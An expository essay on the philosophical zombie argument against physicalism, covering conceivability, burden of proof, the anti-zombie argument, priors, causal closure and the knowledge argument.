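Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, even if only under different laws of nature. Few people dispute premise 3. Robert Kirk explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* with a metaphor from Saul Kripke. Suppose God has just created the whole physical universe. Physicalists have to say that this was enough to provide for experience, but if a zombie world is possible, God had more to do.

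Philosophers disagree mainly about the other two premises. Among those who chose one of the three answers about zombies in the PhilPapers poll, about four in five accepted premise 1, but three in five of the people who accepted it rejected premise 2.

How plausible the premises are depends on what "conceivable" means, and Chalmers distinguishes two senses. A claim is conceivable at first sight if you cannot rule it out by reasoning when you first consider it. It is ideally conceivable if no amount of good reasoning could rule it out. "2 + 2 = 5" is not conceivable in either sense. The denial of a long and difficult theorem is conceivable to most people at first sight, but it is not ideally conceivable, because the theorem can be proved. That pigs fly is almost certainly conceivable in both senses.

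The other distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A claim is negatively conceivable if reasoning cannot rule it out. It is positively conceivable if you can imagine a situation in which it is true and keep adding details without running into a contradiction. So a claim can be negatively conceivable even if you can't imagine a situation in which it is true.

The argument needs ideal conceivability, because the denial of a theorem is impossible even if it seems conceivable at first. Kirk points out that a weaker sense makes premise 1 easier to accept but premise 2 harder. If a claim counted as conceivable whenever someone could fully understand its terms without seeing that it was false, it would be conceivable that pi is a fraction of two whole numbers, which is impossible. Below, "the conceivability principle" means the strong form of premise 2, that whatever is ideally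 conceivable is possible. Chalmers defends it for both negative and positive conceivability, though he thinks the positive version is safer.

Water seems to be a counterexample to the claim that whatever we can conceive is possible. We can conceive that water is not H2O, but if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers answers that we are imagining a possible world where some other liquid looks and behaves like water, and that our only mistake is to call it water. He thinks we cannot make the same mistake about pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

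We might make it about the physical facts, however. Physics describes what mass does, but perhaps not what it is in itself. The twin we imagine might then have particles that behave like Anna's but differ in their inner nature. Chalmers therefore concludes only that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. Russellian monists think that experience depends on the inner nature of matter. Chalmers says this view is arguably a form of physicalism, though a radical one.

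### Chalmers's rule

In chapter 3 of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers says he finds it as obvious that zombies are logically possible as that a mile-high unicycle is. Nobody has built such a unicycle, but the description seems coherent, and there is little to do except repeat it to someone who insists that it hides a contradiction. In general, he says, "a certain burden of proof" lies on people who call a description impossible. Anyone who rejects the unicycle has to point to something in the meaning of "mile-high" or "unicycle" that might lead to a contradiction, and can't just invent a definition on which a unicycle must be shorter than the Statue of Liberty. If no reasonable analysis makes a contradiction even plausible, there is "a natural assumption in favor of logical possibility". Three pages later he applies this rule to zombies. By "logically possible" he means roughly what he later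 called conceivable, so the rule supports premise 1 and not the conceivability principle.

He also gives arguments that do not need the rule. In one, the people of a large nation each imitate one neuron of Anna's brain, exchange signals by radio and together control a robot body. Many people doubt that such a system would have experiences. Chalmers suspects that it would, but he needs only the doubt to make sense. He argues that if it makes sense to say that a nation organised like Anna's brain feels nothing, it makes sense to say the same of Anna's twin. Replacing people with neurons makes no relevant difference, because nothing in the concept of a neuron implies experience.

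Cottrell (1999) is suspicious of using the nation example to help people imagine zombies. It is like helping someone who cannot imagine that all the money in the United States is counterfeit by asking them to imagine this of a small, poor country, then pointing out that the two monetary systems do not differ in principle. We may find it easier to deny experience to the nation only because it is so unlike us. A reader who accepts that the two cases are alike could just as well conclude that the nation must have experiences.

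The rule itself is an argument from ignorance. Finding no contradiction is good evidence that there is none only if we would probably have found one, just as a drug test that detects no harm is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have detected harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think a description is as likely as not to hide a contradiction, and after careful thought you find none. If careful thought would reveal a hidden contradiction 95 per cent of the time, the odds that there is one fall from 1:1 to 1:20. If it would reveal one only 10 per cent of the time, the odds fall only to 9:10. We would very probably notice a contradiction in the idea of a tall unicycle, so the rule works well there. It is much less clear how likely we would be to notice one in the idea of a zombie.

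### Contradictions that nobody has noticed

Eliezer Yudkowsky says in an essay on the website Read the Sequences that the zombie world may contain a contradiction we don't see at first glance. A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true together, and it can be hard to tell whether they can. For example, any three of the statements "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then not A" and "A" can be true together, but all four cannot, and you have to work through them to see why. Nobody can check hundreds of longer statements in their head, and computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case.

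Yudkowsky's other comparison is with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. When he wrote, nobody knew whether it was true. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge announced a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. So for more than 160 years mathematicians could suppose that the hypothesis was false without finding the contradiction this led to. It would have been a mistake to assume that its falsity was possible until somebody proved otherwise.

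Clifton (2006), in *Ways to Skin the Zombie Cat*, compares the zombie question to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when Clifton wrote. People could conceive of it being true and of it being false, though one of these is impossible. Clifton thinks that zombies are likewise conceivable at first sight, but that we do not know whether they are ideally conceivable. He expects scientists to find out whether the physical facts entail experience, and thinks that until then the zombie argument cannot be used against physicalism.

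Chalmers agrees that the truth and the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture are not both ideally conceivable. He also accepts that we can misdescribe what we imagine. Someone might picture mathematicians announcing a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and think they had conceived of the theorem being false. But the theorem is true, so they have only pictured mathematicians making a mistake. Similarly, someone might picture Anna's physical twin, add the words "but she feels nothing", and be wrong about the twin they have pictured.

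Chalmers thinks that the idea of a zombie contains no hidden contradiction. He holds that all physical concepts are about how things are arranged and how they change, so deriving a contradiction would require a link between such concepts and the concept of pain. The only candidate he considers remotely tenable is that "pain" *means* a state that plays a certain role in a person's thinking and behaviour. He rejects this because one could explain everything about the role without explaining how pain feels. In *The Conscious Mind* he says that one might as well define "world peace" as "a ham sandwich", which would make world peace easy to achieve but hardly worth having. If he is right, neither further reflection nor new discoveries in neuroscience will reveal a contradiction. He also thinks that we can know what is ideally conceivable without being perfect reasoners. For example, we know that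 "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable, and that the existence of at least one person is.

Chalmers argues that finding a contradiction in the idea of a zombie would require a functional definition of experience, and that experience has none. This is a much better reason to think zombies are conceivable than the fact that nobody has found a contradiction. But type-A physicalists think experience does have a functional definition. They need to give one that does not simply change the subject, and Chalmers needs to argue that no such definition can succeed. Assigning the burden of proof to one side does not settle which side is right.

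### Whether we can check the description

Cottrell accepts that, for some strange descriptions, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the thing described is inconceivable. Cottrell's examples are a unicorn and a man who behaves normally but has a skull full of sawdust. A unicorn is a white horse with a horn, and we can check that the two ideas fit together by drawing one. For the man, we could make a film in which he complains of a minor illness, his brain scan comes out blank, and an astonished surgeon opens his head. No such man could live in our world, but the film would show that we understand what we are imagining.

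We cannot check the idea of a zombie by imagining a film about one, because a faithful film would be exactly like a film about an ordinary person. A glassy stare, or an odd reluctance to talk about feelings, would break the rule that zombies behave as we do. Cottrell therefore thinks that a neutral umpire would require opponents of zombies to say why they find them inconceivable, and defenders to say more about what they are conceiving. Chalmers says that "all is dark inside" a zombie, but this does not help, because darkness is something we experience, for instance when we look into a coal cellar, and a zombie experiences nothing.

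Cottrell tests the idea by asking us to remove experience one sense at a time. Imagine a man whose eyes give him all the usual information but no visual experience. He can read a newspaper and walk over rough ground. He describes the yellow and orange leaves outside his window in detail, then adds that he cannot actually see any of this as he used to. Cottrell would think the man was suffering from a delusion. Or suppose you wake up one morning with all your senses working but no sensory experience. Would you first notice the sunlight and the smell of coffee, or that you were experiencing neither? If you still complained about the traffic noise and meant it, you would apparently not have noticed that it no longer sounded like anything.

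A defender of zombies can say that the man in the first story is not a zombie, since he talks differently from people who see. A true zombie would have a brain that works as ours does, so it would never report that anything was missing. This is very strange but not obviously contradictory. Cottrell points out that Chalmers himself finds it hard to accept a related case, in which a person's experiences switch back and forth without the person noticing, and calls it "only just" logically possible. Cottrell says the step from "only just" conceivable to "not quite" conceivable seems small.

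These examples don't show that zombies are inconceivable. No film could show that Anna has experiences either, and we have no trouble conceiving that she does. A dualist has no reason to accept that we can conceive only of what we could check from the outside, which would settle the dispute in advance. But Cottrell is right that we cannot treat zombies like unicorns. We readily accept that unicorns are conceivable because we know how to check the idea, and we have no comparable check for zombies.

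### Imagining that an experience is absent

Someone who seems to picture a zombie clearly may not be picturing one. Eric Marcus argued this in *Why Zombies are Inconceivable* (2004), which Clifton summarises. Marcus says we can imagine Abraham Lincoln from the outside, as a body with a certain shape, or from the inside, by imagining how the world looked to him and what he felt. When we imagine from the outside that something is missing, we picture the place where it would have been, such as an empty chair. Marcus thinks we cannot do this from the inside, because there is no background against which an experience could be missing, and we would have to imagine what it is like to have no experience at all.

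According to Marcus, people who think they are imagining a zombie are imagining a body without imagining any experience, which is different from imagining that experience is absent. Similarly, you can imagine an exact physical copy of the Earth without thinking about its mountains, but it does not follow that such a copy could lack mountains.

Chalmers replies that we often conceive of absences. We can imagine a world without angels, or a world that contains only one particle, and he thinks it is no harder to imagine a world without consciousness. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Marcus objects only to imagining the absence of experience from the inside. But a dualist does not have to do that, just as we do not picture a rock from the inside when we think that it feels nothing.

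Chalmers also replies that his argument would work just as well if Anna's physical duplicate was conscious but saw, for one moment, a slightly different shade at the edge of her visual field. Their experiences would differ while all the physical facts were the same, which is enough to contradict physicalism. Marcus's objection does not apply here, because we can imagine both shades. But Clifton's still applies, since we may have overlooked a contradiction in the idea that two identical brains could produce different shades.

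### Whether the demand begs the question

Clifton argues that, quite apart from how good we are at finding contradictions, the rule is unfair. Suppose that a physicalist accepts the burden and tries to prove that there could be no zombie twin of Clifton's cat, Louie. Let I*x* mean that *x* is physically identical to Louie, and L*x* that *x* lacks consciousness. Chalmers claims that there could be a world in which this is true:

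∃*x* (I*x* and L*x*), that is, something is physically identical to Louie and lacks consciousness.

To refute him, the physicalist has to prove that the following is true in every such world:

∀*x* (if I*x*, then not L*x*), that is, whatever is physically identical to Louie is conscious.

This means that Louie's physical make-up is enough to make a creature conscious, which is a central claim of physicalism. So the rule requires physicalists to prove physicalism and lets everyone assume it is false until they do. Clifton concludes that an argument against physicalism that relies on the rule begs the question.

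Clifton is right about someone who relies only on the rule that zombies are possible until proven otherwise. Physicalism is false if zombies are possible, so the rule presumes that physicalism is false until proven otherwise. But this does not refute Chalmers's whole case, because he gives reasons for thinking that zombies are conceivable, such as the failure of functional definitions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise, and this is a fault in the argument only if that premise has no support apart from the conclusion. Clifton also makes the burden heavier than Chalmers does. Chalmers asks for "some idea" of where a contradiction might lie, so a plausible functional definition of pain would satisfy him without a proof of physicalism. A type-B physicalist, who rejects premise 2 instead, does not need to find a contradiction.

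### The anti-zombie argument

Even if we accept both the rule and the conceivability principle, a physicalist can use them too. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, imagines beings that are physically identical to us, live in a world with no non-physical properties, and have exactly the same experiences as we do. He calls them anti-zombies. Anna's anti-zombie twin feels her burn just as Anna does, but her pain is entirely physical. If physicalism is true, we are all anti-zombies. Here are the two arguments side by side:

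| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We can conceive of a zombie twin of Anna. | We can conceive of an anti-zombie twin of Anna. |
| 2 | If we can, a zombie twin is possible. | If we can, an anti-zombie twin is possible. |
| 3 | If a zombie twin is possible, Anna's pain is not physical. | If an anti-zombie twin is possible, Anna's pain is physical. |
| 4 | So Anna's pain is not physical. | So Anna's pain is physical. |

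In line 1 of both arguments, we have to imagine that something is missing. The zombie lacks experience, and the anti-zombie lacks anything non-physical. Neither description is obviously contradictory. Many people find it harder to imagine that pain is physical, but Frankish thinks that difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, yet we cannot rule out either just by thinking.

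Line 2 is the conceivability principle in both arguments, so anyone who uses it for zombies has to allow it for anti-zombies.

Line 3 of the anti-zombie argument can move from what is merely possible to what is actually the case because the physical facts in the anti-zombie world *necessitate* the twin's pain, which means that every possible world with those physical facts contains that pain. Our world has the same physical facts, so they necessitate Anna's pain too. A dualist could suggest that Anna has two pains that feel the same, one physical and one not, but Frankish dismisses this because nobody has any reason to believe it.

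The zombie and anti-zombie arguments cannot both be sound. In a world with all the physical features of ours and nothing else, people either have experiences or do not. If they do, they are anti-zombies and zombies are impossible. If they do not, they are zombies and anti-zombies are impossible. So anyone who accepts the conceivability principle and thinks zombies are possible has to say that anti-zombies are inconceivable. Chalmers's rule places the burden on those who call a description impossible, so the dualist now has to find a contradiction in the description of anti-zombies.

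Chalmers responds to a similar argument that starts from the claim that physicalism is conceivable. He says physicalism may be conceivable at first sight but not obviously in any stronger sense, and that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He does not think either side should use the claim as a premise. But he holds that reasoning alone can establish the conceivability principle and that zombies are conceivable, so he infers that physicalism is not ideally conceivable. Frankish replies that a physicalist can reason in the same way from the conceivability of anti-zombies to the inconceivability of zombies. He also sees no reason why "zombies are conceivable" should be an acceptable premise if "anti-zombies are conceivable" is not.

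A dualist might use another argument, such as the one about Mary, to show by reasoning alone that physicalism is false, and hence that the idea of an anti-zombie is contradictory. Frankish suspects that such arguments also depend on the conceivability of zombies. Even if they don't, a dualist who has one doesn't need the zombie argument.

It is less clear that the two arguments are equally good when "conceivable" has its positive sense. Someone who pictures a brain and remembers a pain may have imagined two things together rather than one thing that is both. Marcus raises a similar doubt about zombies, that someone who pictures a body without thinking of pain has not imagined that the pain is absent. These doubts may not be equally serious, but a dualist who dismisses anti-zombies on such grounds cannot defend zombies just by reporting a clear picture of one.

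Frankish concludes that we have to give up either the conceivability principle, the conceivability of zombies or the conceivability of anti-zombies. Type-B physicalists can give up the principle, as he recommends. Type-A physicalists can keep the principle and reject zombies, but then they have the burden of showing that zombies are inconceivable. Frankish thinks they may have a better chance of doing this than dualists have of showing that anti-zombies are inconceivable, because they can argue that experiences are functional states. This would rule out zombies without assuming physicalism, since something non-physical might also carry out the functions.

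### Balog's stalemate

In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog doubts that either side can win by arguing about what is conceivable. Apart from the premise that somebody has experiences, the zombie argument relies on reasoning alone, so its defenders must hold that we can know without experiments that a purely physical being could not have experiences. Physicalists can reply that the idea of a purely physical being with experiences contains no contradiction. They can support this with the phenomenal concept strategy, which explains why zombies would seem conceivable to us even if we were purely physical. On this explanation, the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible might hold for everything except experience.

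The dualist can argue that, because zombies are conceivable and the conceivability principle is true, purely physical beings with experiences only *seem* conceivable. The physicalist can argue that such beings are conceivable, so the principle must be false. Both can defend their positions consistently, and Balog finds no shared principle that would decide between them. Experiments would not help either, since a dualist who agrees that all our actions have complete physical explanations expects the same correlations between brain states and experiences as the physicalist.

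If so, Chalmers's rule cannot break the stalemate, because each side can use it to demand a contradiction from the other. Balog suggests that physicalism and dualism are both true, and that they describe one reality with different basic concepts, including different concepts of property, law and possibility. When the dualist says that Anna's twin could have felt nothing and the physicalist says that she could not, they would then mean different things by "could". This would explain why neither can refute the other, but few dualists or physicalists are likely to accept that they had not really been disagreeing.

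Balog's suggestion also assumes, only for the sake of argument, that the two views are equally good in other respects. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, however, think physicalism is the better explanation overall. If they are right, physicalists could admit that they have found no contradiction in the idea of a zombie and still have good reason to think zombies are impossible.

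## Whether physicalism deserves to be the default

If arguments about conceivability end in a stalemate, much depends on which view we had reason to hold before considering them. Physicalists usually think it was physicalism, and that anyone who wants to add something non-physical to the world therefore has to give a reason for it. They may be right, but treating physicalism as the default also needs some support.

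Physicalism's popularity gives it a slight claim to be the default. In the 2020 PhilPapers poll, 52 per cent favoured it, but support came to 48.5 per cent when the pollsters corrected for respondents' gender and specialities and counted those who skipped the question. According to a blog post, Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), about three-quarters of the non-physicalists are dualists, and the rest are panpsychists, who think that experience is a basic feature of all matter. On a separate question, 62 per cent said that there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30 per cent said that there is not, so quite a few physicalists seem to agree that experience is unusually difficult to explain.

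Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, suggest that a view becomes a community's default when most members *believe* that most members hold it. If most philosophers were dualists but thought that most of their colleagues were physicalists, dualists would still have to argue for their view at greater length. This kind of default is a fact about philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers do not treat a view's popularity as evidence that it is true, because philosophers arguably converge on answers less than scientists do.

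The choice of default can decide what a person ends up believing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument for dualism is three times as likely to look sound to careful readers if dualism is true as if it is false. If a reader starts out giving dualism a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9), the argument raises that to 25 per cent (3 to 9). If another starts at 50 per cent (1 to 1), it raises that to 75 per cent (3 to 1). They agree about the argument's strength and neither makes a mistake, but the first should conclude that dualism is probably false and the second that it is probably true.

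A second argument of the same strength would bring the more sceptical reader to even odds, but only if it were independent. The arguments about Mary and zombies are not independent, because both assume that there are no brute necessities, and both fail if that is false. So it matters a lot whether anything justifies starting at 10 per cent rather than 50. Physicalists appeal to the simplicity of their theory, the record of physical explanation and causal closure.

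### Simplicity

In 1959 J. J. C. Smart, who argued that sensations are brain processes, complained that sensations as dualists conceive of them would be "nomological danglers" (from the Greek *nomos*, law). Gertler explains the phrase as meaning something that arises from physical processes but gives rise to nothing itself. Smart thought the laws responsible for such things "would be like nothing so far known in science".

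This complaint applies only to dualists who think experience has no effects. But all dualist theories have a greater number of basic kinds of thing and basic laws than physicalism does. On top of physics, dualists need laws that link some brain states to the smell of coffee, others to the pain of a burn, and so on. Physicalists don't need these laws because they think the physical facts already settle what Anna feels.

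Gertler answers that simplicity helps us choose only between theories that fit the data equally well. A detective should prefer one burglar to two if one could have left all the evidence, but not if there are two people's fingerprints on the safe. Dualists think that what we learn from introspection is like the second set of prints, because no physical theory accounts for it. A physicalist can reply that introspection gives us unclear evidence, and that if a simpler theory might be enough, we should examine that evidence more closely before we conclude that anything nonphysical exists.

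The physicalist is now using simplicity to cast doubt on the evidence, so they need a reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The obvious reason is that scientists prefer simple theories and science has been very successful, but Michael Huemer, whom Gertler cites, pointed out in 2009 that this reasoning is circular. We think a successful theory is true because its truth is the simplest explanation of its success, which already assumes that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Elliott Sober argued in the same year that we may be able to justify favouring simple theories for their predictive accuracy without being able to show that they are more likely to be true. Predictive accuracy does not help us choose between physicalism and a dualism in which experience accompanies brain activity without affecting it, since both predict the same behaviour.

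Probability theory does not give a reason to treat physicalism as the default either. A theory is at least as probable as one that makes the same claims and adds others, but physicalism does not claim less than dualism. Both accept the findings of physics, but dualists add that something else exists and physicalists add that nothing else does. Only someone who accepted the physics and took no position on whether anything else exists would claim less than either.

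Dualists cannot dismiss simplicity altogether, though. Most of them believe that the laws linking brains to experiences are the same for everyone, although each has observed only one case from the inside. A theory on which a brain state is painful in Anna but not in the neurologist would fit everything Anna has observed, but she rejects it because it is needlessly complicated. So simplicity seems to deserve some weight, perhaps enough to set the starting probability of dualism somewhat below 50 per cent. But nobody has shown how much weight it deserves, and it gives no particular reason to choose a figure as low as 10 per cent.

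### The record of physical explanation

People once explained thunder by a god with a hammer, and now explain it by electrical discharges. Physicalists expect explanations of the mind to go the same way. In this form the argument is not very strong, because thunder was always a public event with public causes, and dualists say experience is not. David Papineau's more careful version is about the causes of physical events, not experience itself.

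Papineau's *Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) traces how scientists changed their minds about what can move matter. In the early seventeenth century, the leading physicists thought that bodies affect one another only by collision. Leibniz saw that this meant an immaterial mind, as Descartes conceived it, could not move anything, and proposed that God had arranged for mind and body to run in parallel. Newton's physics, however, allowed forces that act without contact and did not limit how many kinds there were, so early Newtonians believed in mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism.

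Papineau recounts the history of physicalism partly to answer the charge that it is an unargued commitment. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted the conservation of energy. This still allowed mental forces, but only ones that followed strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might create energy from nothing. Twentieth-century physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required anything beyond the basic forces that also act outside living bodies. By the middle of the century, few scientists still believed in separate mental forces, and in the 1950s philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism. If Papineau is right, philosophers became physicalists when they did because of what scientists had found.

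In *In Defence of Interactionism*, Koksvik (2006) reconstructs two arguments that Papineau draws from this history. One is that forces which once seemed special have regularly turned out to be made up of a few basic ones, so we should expect the same of mental forces. The other is that if mental forces did act in the brain, physiologists should have noticed some sign of them by now. Koksvik defends interactionism, the kind of dualism on which experiences and brains affect each other, and replies to both arguments that how far we should extend a trend depends on whether we have reason to think the next case is different. A chemist who has handled fifty metals, all solid at room temperature, should expect the next one to be solid too, unless it is mercury and she has already seen that it is liquid. Koksvik thinks that dualists have similar grounds for treating the brain as an exception, because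 the arguments for dualism show that experience is unlike anything else in nature. Koksvik adds that neuroscientists in 2006 could often say little more than which areas of the brain become active during a task.

The comparison with mercury also shows what is wrong with this answer. The chemist saw the mercury pour, but nobody has seen an experience move a neuron. Even a sound argument for dualism would show only that experience is not physical, not that it has physical effects. Koksvik goes too far in concluding that the physiological evidence does "no independent work" against interactionism. As with the drug test, it matters how good the search was. If only whole working brains have experiences, a nerve cell studied on its own would show nothing unusual even if interactionism were true. Studies of working brains are a better test, and they improve as neuroscientists record more. So far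 the evidence counts against interactionism, though not decisively.

Evidence that all behaviour has physical causes does not count against dualists who already agree that it does, and Gertler argues that no observations could establish physicalism by themselves. Seeing a cat on a mat shows you that a cat can be on a mat, but observation cannot show you that something is impossible. Physicalists claim that it is impossible for Anna's brain to be as it is without her feeling pain. Even a perfect correlation between pain and some kind of brain activity would be compatible with dualism, as McLaughlin granted. To say that the activity necessitates the pain, the physicalist has to rely on armchair reasoning, just as the dualist does when thinking about zombies.

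### Causal closure and the exclusion argument

The record helps physicalists most by supporting causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Physicalists use closure in what Gertler calls their most influential argument. Jaegwon Kim developed its modern form in the 1980s, and it goes by the name of the exclusion argument because full physical causes seem to exclude any others. In Papineau's version, slightly reworded:

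1. Some experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a full cause in the physical events that came before it.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not always have two separate full causes.
4. So the experiences that have physical effects are identical with some part of the physical causes.

Anna's pain makes her cry out, and the activity in her nerves and muscles is also enough to cause the cry. Unless every such cry has two full causes, the pain must be part of that activity.

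The wording of closure matters. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several versions, including two of Papineau's. In one, every physical effect has a *sufficient* physical cause. In the other, it has a *complete* one, meaning that physical causes fix the effect's probability. The second version allows for quantum mechanics, on which some events may happen by chance. If Anna's pain made a real difference to what her neurons did, it would have to change those probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physical causes would already have fixed them.

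The exclusion argument's conclusion, that pain is identical with a certain kind of human brain activity, is stronger than most physicalists want, because it implies that a creature with a different sort of brain can't feel pain. Most physicalists therefore say only that brain activity necessitates pain. Kim argued that they then have the same problem as the dualist, since the brain activity seems to leave nothing for the pain to cause. They usually reply that the pain is not an additional cause in any objectionable sense, because it requires nothing beyond the brain activity. This reply seems reasonable, but it shows that physicalists too have to decide which kinds of double causation to accept.

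A dualist can escape the conclusion by denying one of the three premises.

#### Experience has no physical effects

Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity causes Anna's pain but the pain causes nothing physical. Koksvik objects that this clashes with almost everything people believe about why they act, such as that we buy chocolate because it tastes good and avoid humiliation because it feels bad. Epiphenomenalists can explain these beliefs by saying that one brain state causes both Anna's pain and her cry, so the pain regularly comes just before the cry and we take it to be the cause. In the same way, we regularly see a gun's flash before we hear the bang, though the flash does not cause the bang. Koksvik thinks this explanation is possible but no easier to believe than the claim that other people have no minds.

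Another objection, from evolution, is that pain can't have helped our ancestors survive if it has no effects. Frank Jackson, who was an epiphenomenalist when he devised the Mary thought experiment, answered in 1982 that experience might be a by-product of something useful. Polar bears have heavy coats because natural selection favoured warm ones, though the weight itself doesn't help them. This answer is coherent, and it meets the evolutionary objection as long as the useful brain states could not occur without the experience. But it does not answer the argument that Anna's belief would match her pain only by coincidence.

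#### Every action has two full causes

Gertler illustrates overdetermination with two alarm clocks that go off at the same moment. Either would have woken you, so neither was needed, but that does not mean one of them did nothing. In the same way, Anna's pain and her brain activity could each be a full cause of her cry. But this double causation would have to happen every time an experience led anyone to do anything. According to the encyclopedia, we know of nothing else in nature with such a systematic surplus of causes.

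Koksvik has a different objection. People think that if Anna had not been in pain, she would not have cried out, but on the overdetermination view the brain activity would have made her cry out anyway. The pain still has a causal role, but not the one we thought it had. A dualist could answer that, because laws connect the two, the pain would in practice have been absent only if the brain activity had been absent too. Then it would be true that without the pain she would not have cried out, but this is just as true on the epiphenomenalist's view.

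The objection that nature contains no other surplus causes like these, or no other effects that cause nothing, appeals to simplicity, since no experiment has ruled out either. Anyone who thinks simplicity is a poor guide to truth should therefore also find the exclusion argument less convincing, and physicalists cannot count simplicity and the exclusion argument as two wholly separate reasons to give dualism a low prior.

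#### Closure is false

Interactionists deny closure. Koksvik says they must hold at least that an experience sometimes makes a physical event happen that would not otherwise have happened, or changes how one happens. This would most likely occur in the brain, where a pain might make a neuron fire when it otherwise would not have.

A common objection is that a non-physical pain acting on the brain would break the law of conservation of energy. Koksvik replies that the evidence for the law comes from systems free of outside influence. A brain acted on by a non-physical pain is not such a system, so the law as we have tested it does not apply. Papineau agrees that conservation of energy alone does not rule out mental forces, since they might follow laws and return whatever energy they take. He relies on the physiological evidence to rule them out.

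Other philosophers doubt that closure is a scientific finding. E. J. Lowe complained that people define "physical" as whatever belongs to the closed system of causes, which makes the principle circular. Richard Swinburne thinks closure generalises the conservation laws without justification. Lowe's complaint does not seem to affect a physicalist who uses Mørch's definition of "physical", which does not mention closure. On that definition, closure is a definite claim about neurons that could be false, though few philosophers today think it is. Chalmers endorsed closure in *The Conscious Mind*, but Koksvik reports that by 2002 Chalmers no longer thought it excluded interactionism.

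#### What physics leaves out

Gertler thinks the exclusion argument also has a hidden assumption. If we describe Anna's cry only by its structure and dynamics, as air that moves because certain muscles contract, we should expect to be able to explain it in the same terms. But the exclusion argument works only if such descriptions leave nothing out. If the cry had some further aspect, a physical explanation would not cover it, and Anna's pain might help explain that aspect without duplicating any physical cause. Gertler argues that no experiment could show that physical theory captures everything about the things it describes.

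This seems right about the argument, but it gives dualists less than they might hope for. We want Anna's pain to explain why her mouth opened and a sound came out, and physics does describe those movements. A pain that explained only some hidden aspect of them would not explain why she cried out. Koksvik has the same doubt about Russellian monism. Its supporters can accept closure and still say that experience, as part of the inner nature of matter, is involved in every physical cause, but Koksvik thinks this role is too subtle to match what people mean when they say that pain made them scream.

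### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument because of closure. Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, treats his reasoning as an example of how philosophers ask more of dualists than of physicalists. Jackson did not set it out step by step, but Howard Robinson, who defends dualism, reconstructed it in a 2016 book:

1. If the knowledge argument is sound and closure is true, there are experiences with no physical effects.
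2. The view that experiences have no physical effects is untenable.
3. So either the knowledge argument is unsound or closure is false.
4. The success of science obliges us to believe in closure.
5. So the knowledge argument is unsound.

Robinson objects that this does not tell us what is wrong with the knowledge argument. Epiphenomenalism was never a premise of that argument. Jackson argued that Mary learns a non-physical fact, and the claim that such facts have no effects came afterwards. Robinson thinks Jackson must accept the argument's conclusion unless someone can find a faulty step in it. Deviatko adds that Jackson takes closure for granted, whereas dualists have to build a careful argument from Mary's situation before anyone will take them seriously.

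It can still be reasonable to reject an argument without finding the mistake, if the reason for rejecting the conclusion is better than the reasons for accepting the premises. Chalmers does this when he rejects strong illusionism because people obviously feel pain. Leaving overdetermination aside, the knowledge argument cannot be sound if closure is true and experience makes a difference to what we do. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of closure and 90 per cent sure that experience makes a difference. The chance that at least one of these is wrong is then at most 10 + 10 = 20 per cent, so she can be at most 20 per cent sure that the knowledge argument is sound. If she is only 60 per cent sure of closure, the limit rises to 50 per cent. Jackson's reasoning is therefore as good as the evidence for closure, and Deviatko is right that Jackson needs that evidence. Closure is much less certain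 than Anna's belief that her hand hurts, so this kind of reasoning supports Jackson less strongly than it supports Chalmers.

Deviatko also discusses Daniel Dennett's reply to the knowledge argument, in which Mary's captors try to trick her by handing her a blue banana as the first coloured thing she sees. Dennett says she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour, because someone who knew everything physical about colour vision would know what seeing blue does to her. Deviatko objects that this relies on the physicalist's intuition that physical knowledge is complete. That is true, but the dualist relies on an opposite intuition in saying that Mary would be surprised. Dennett's story gives us no reason to trust the physicalist's intuition over the dualist's.

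### Extraordinary claims

Deviatko agrees with physicalists that dualism has more to prove. Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual. Deviatko thinks the success of natural science makes it extraordinary to claim that something non-physical exists, even though nothing is more obvious than experience. But Deviatko also thinks the knowledge argument is extraordinary evidence, because it could persuade an unbiased inquirer and would explain why there is an explanatory gap.

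Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes's rule if an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability and extraordinary evidence is evidence that would be very improbable if the claim were false. If dualism has a prior of 10 per cent, it becomes more likely than not only when the evidence is more than nine times as probable if dualism is true as if it is false. If the prior is 1 per cent, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as probable.

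By this measure, Mary's surprise is extraordinary evidence only if it would be very improbable in a purely physical world, however rigorous the argument or dramatic its conclusion. Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy deny that it would be. If they are right, her surprise should change neither the sceptical reader's 10 per cent nor the neutral reader's 50. Deviatko therefore needs to answer that strategy to support the claim that the knowledge argument meets Sagan's standard.

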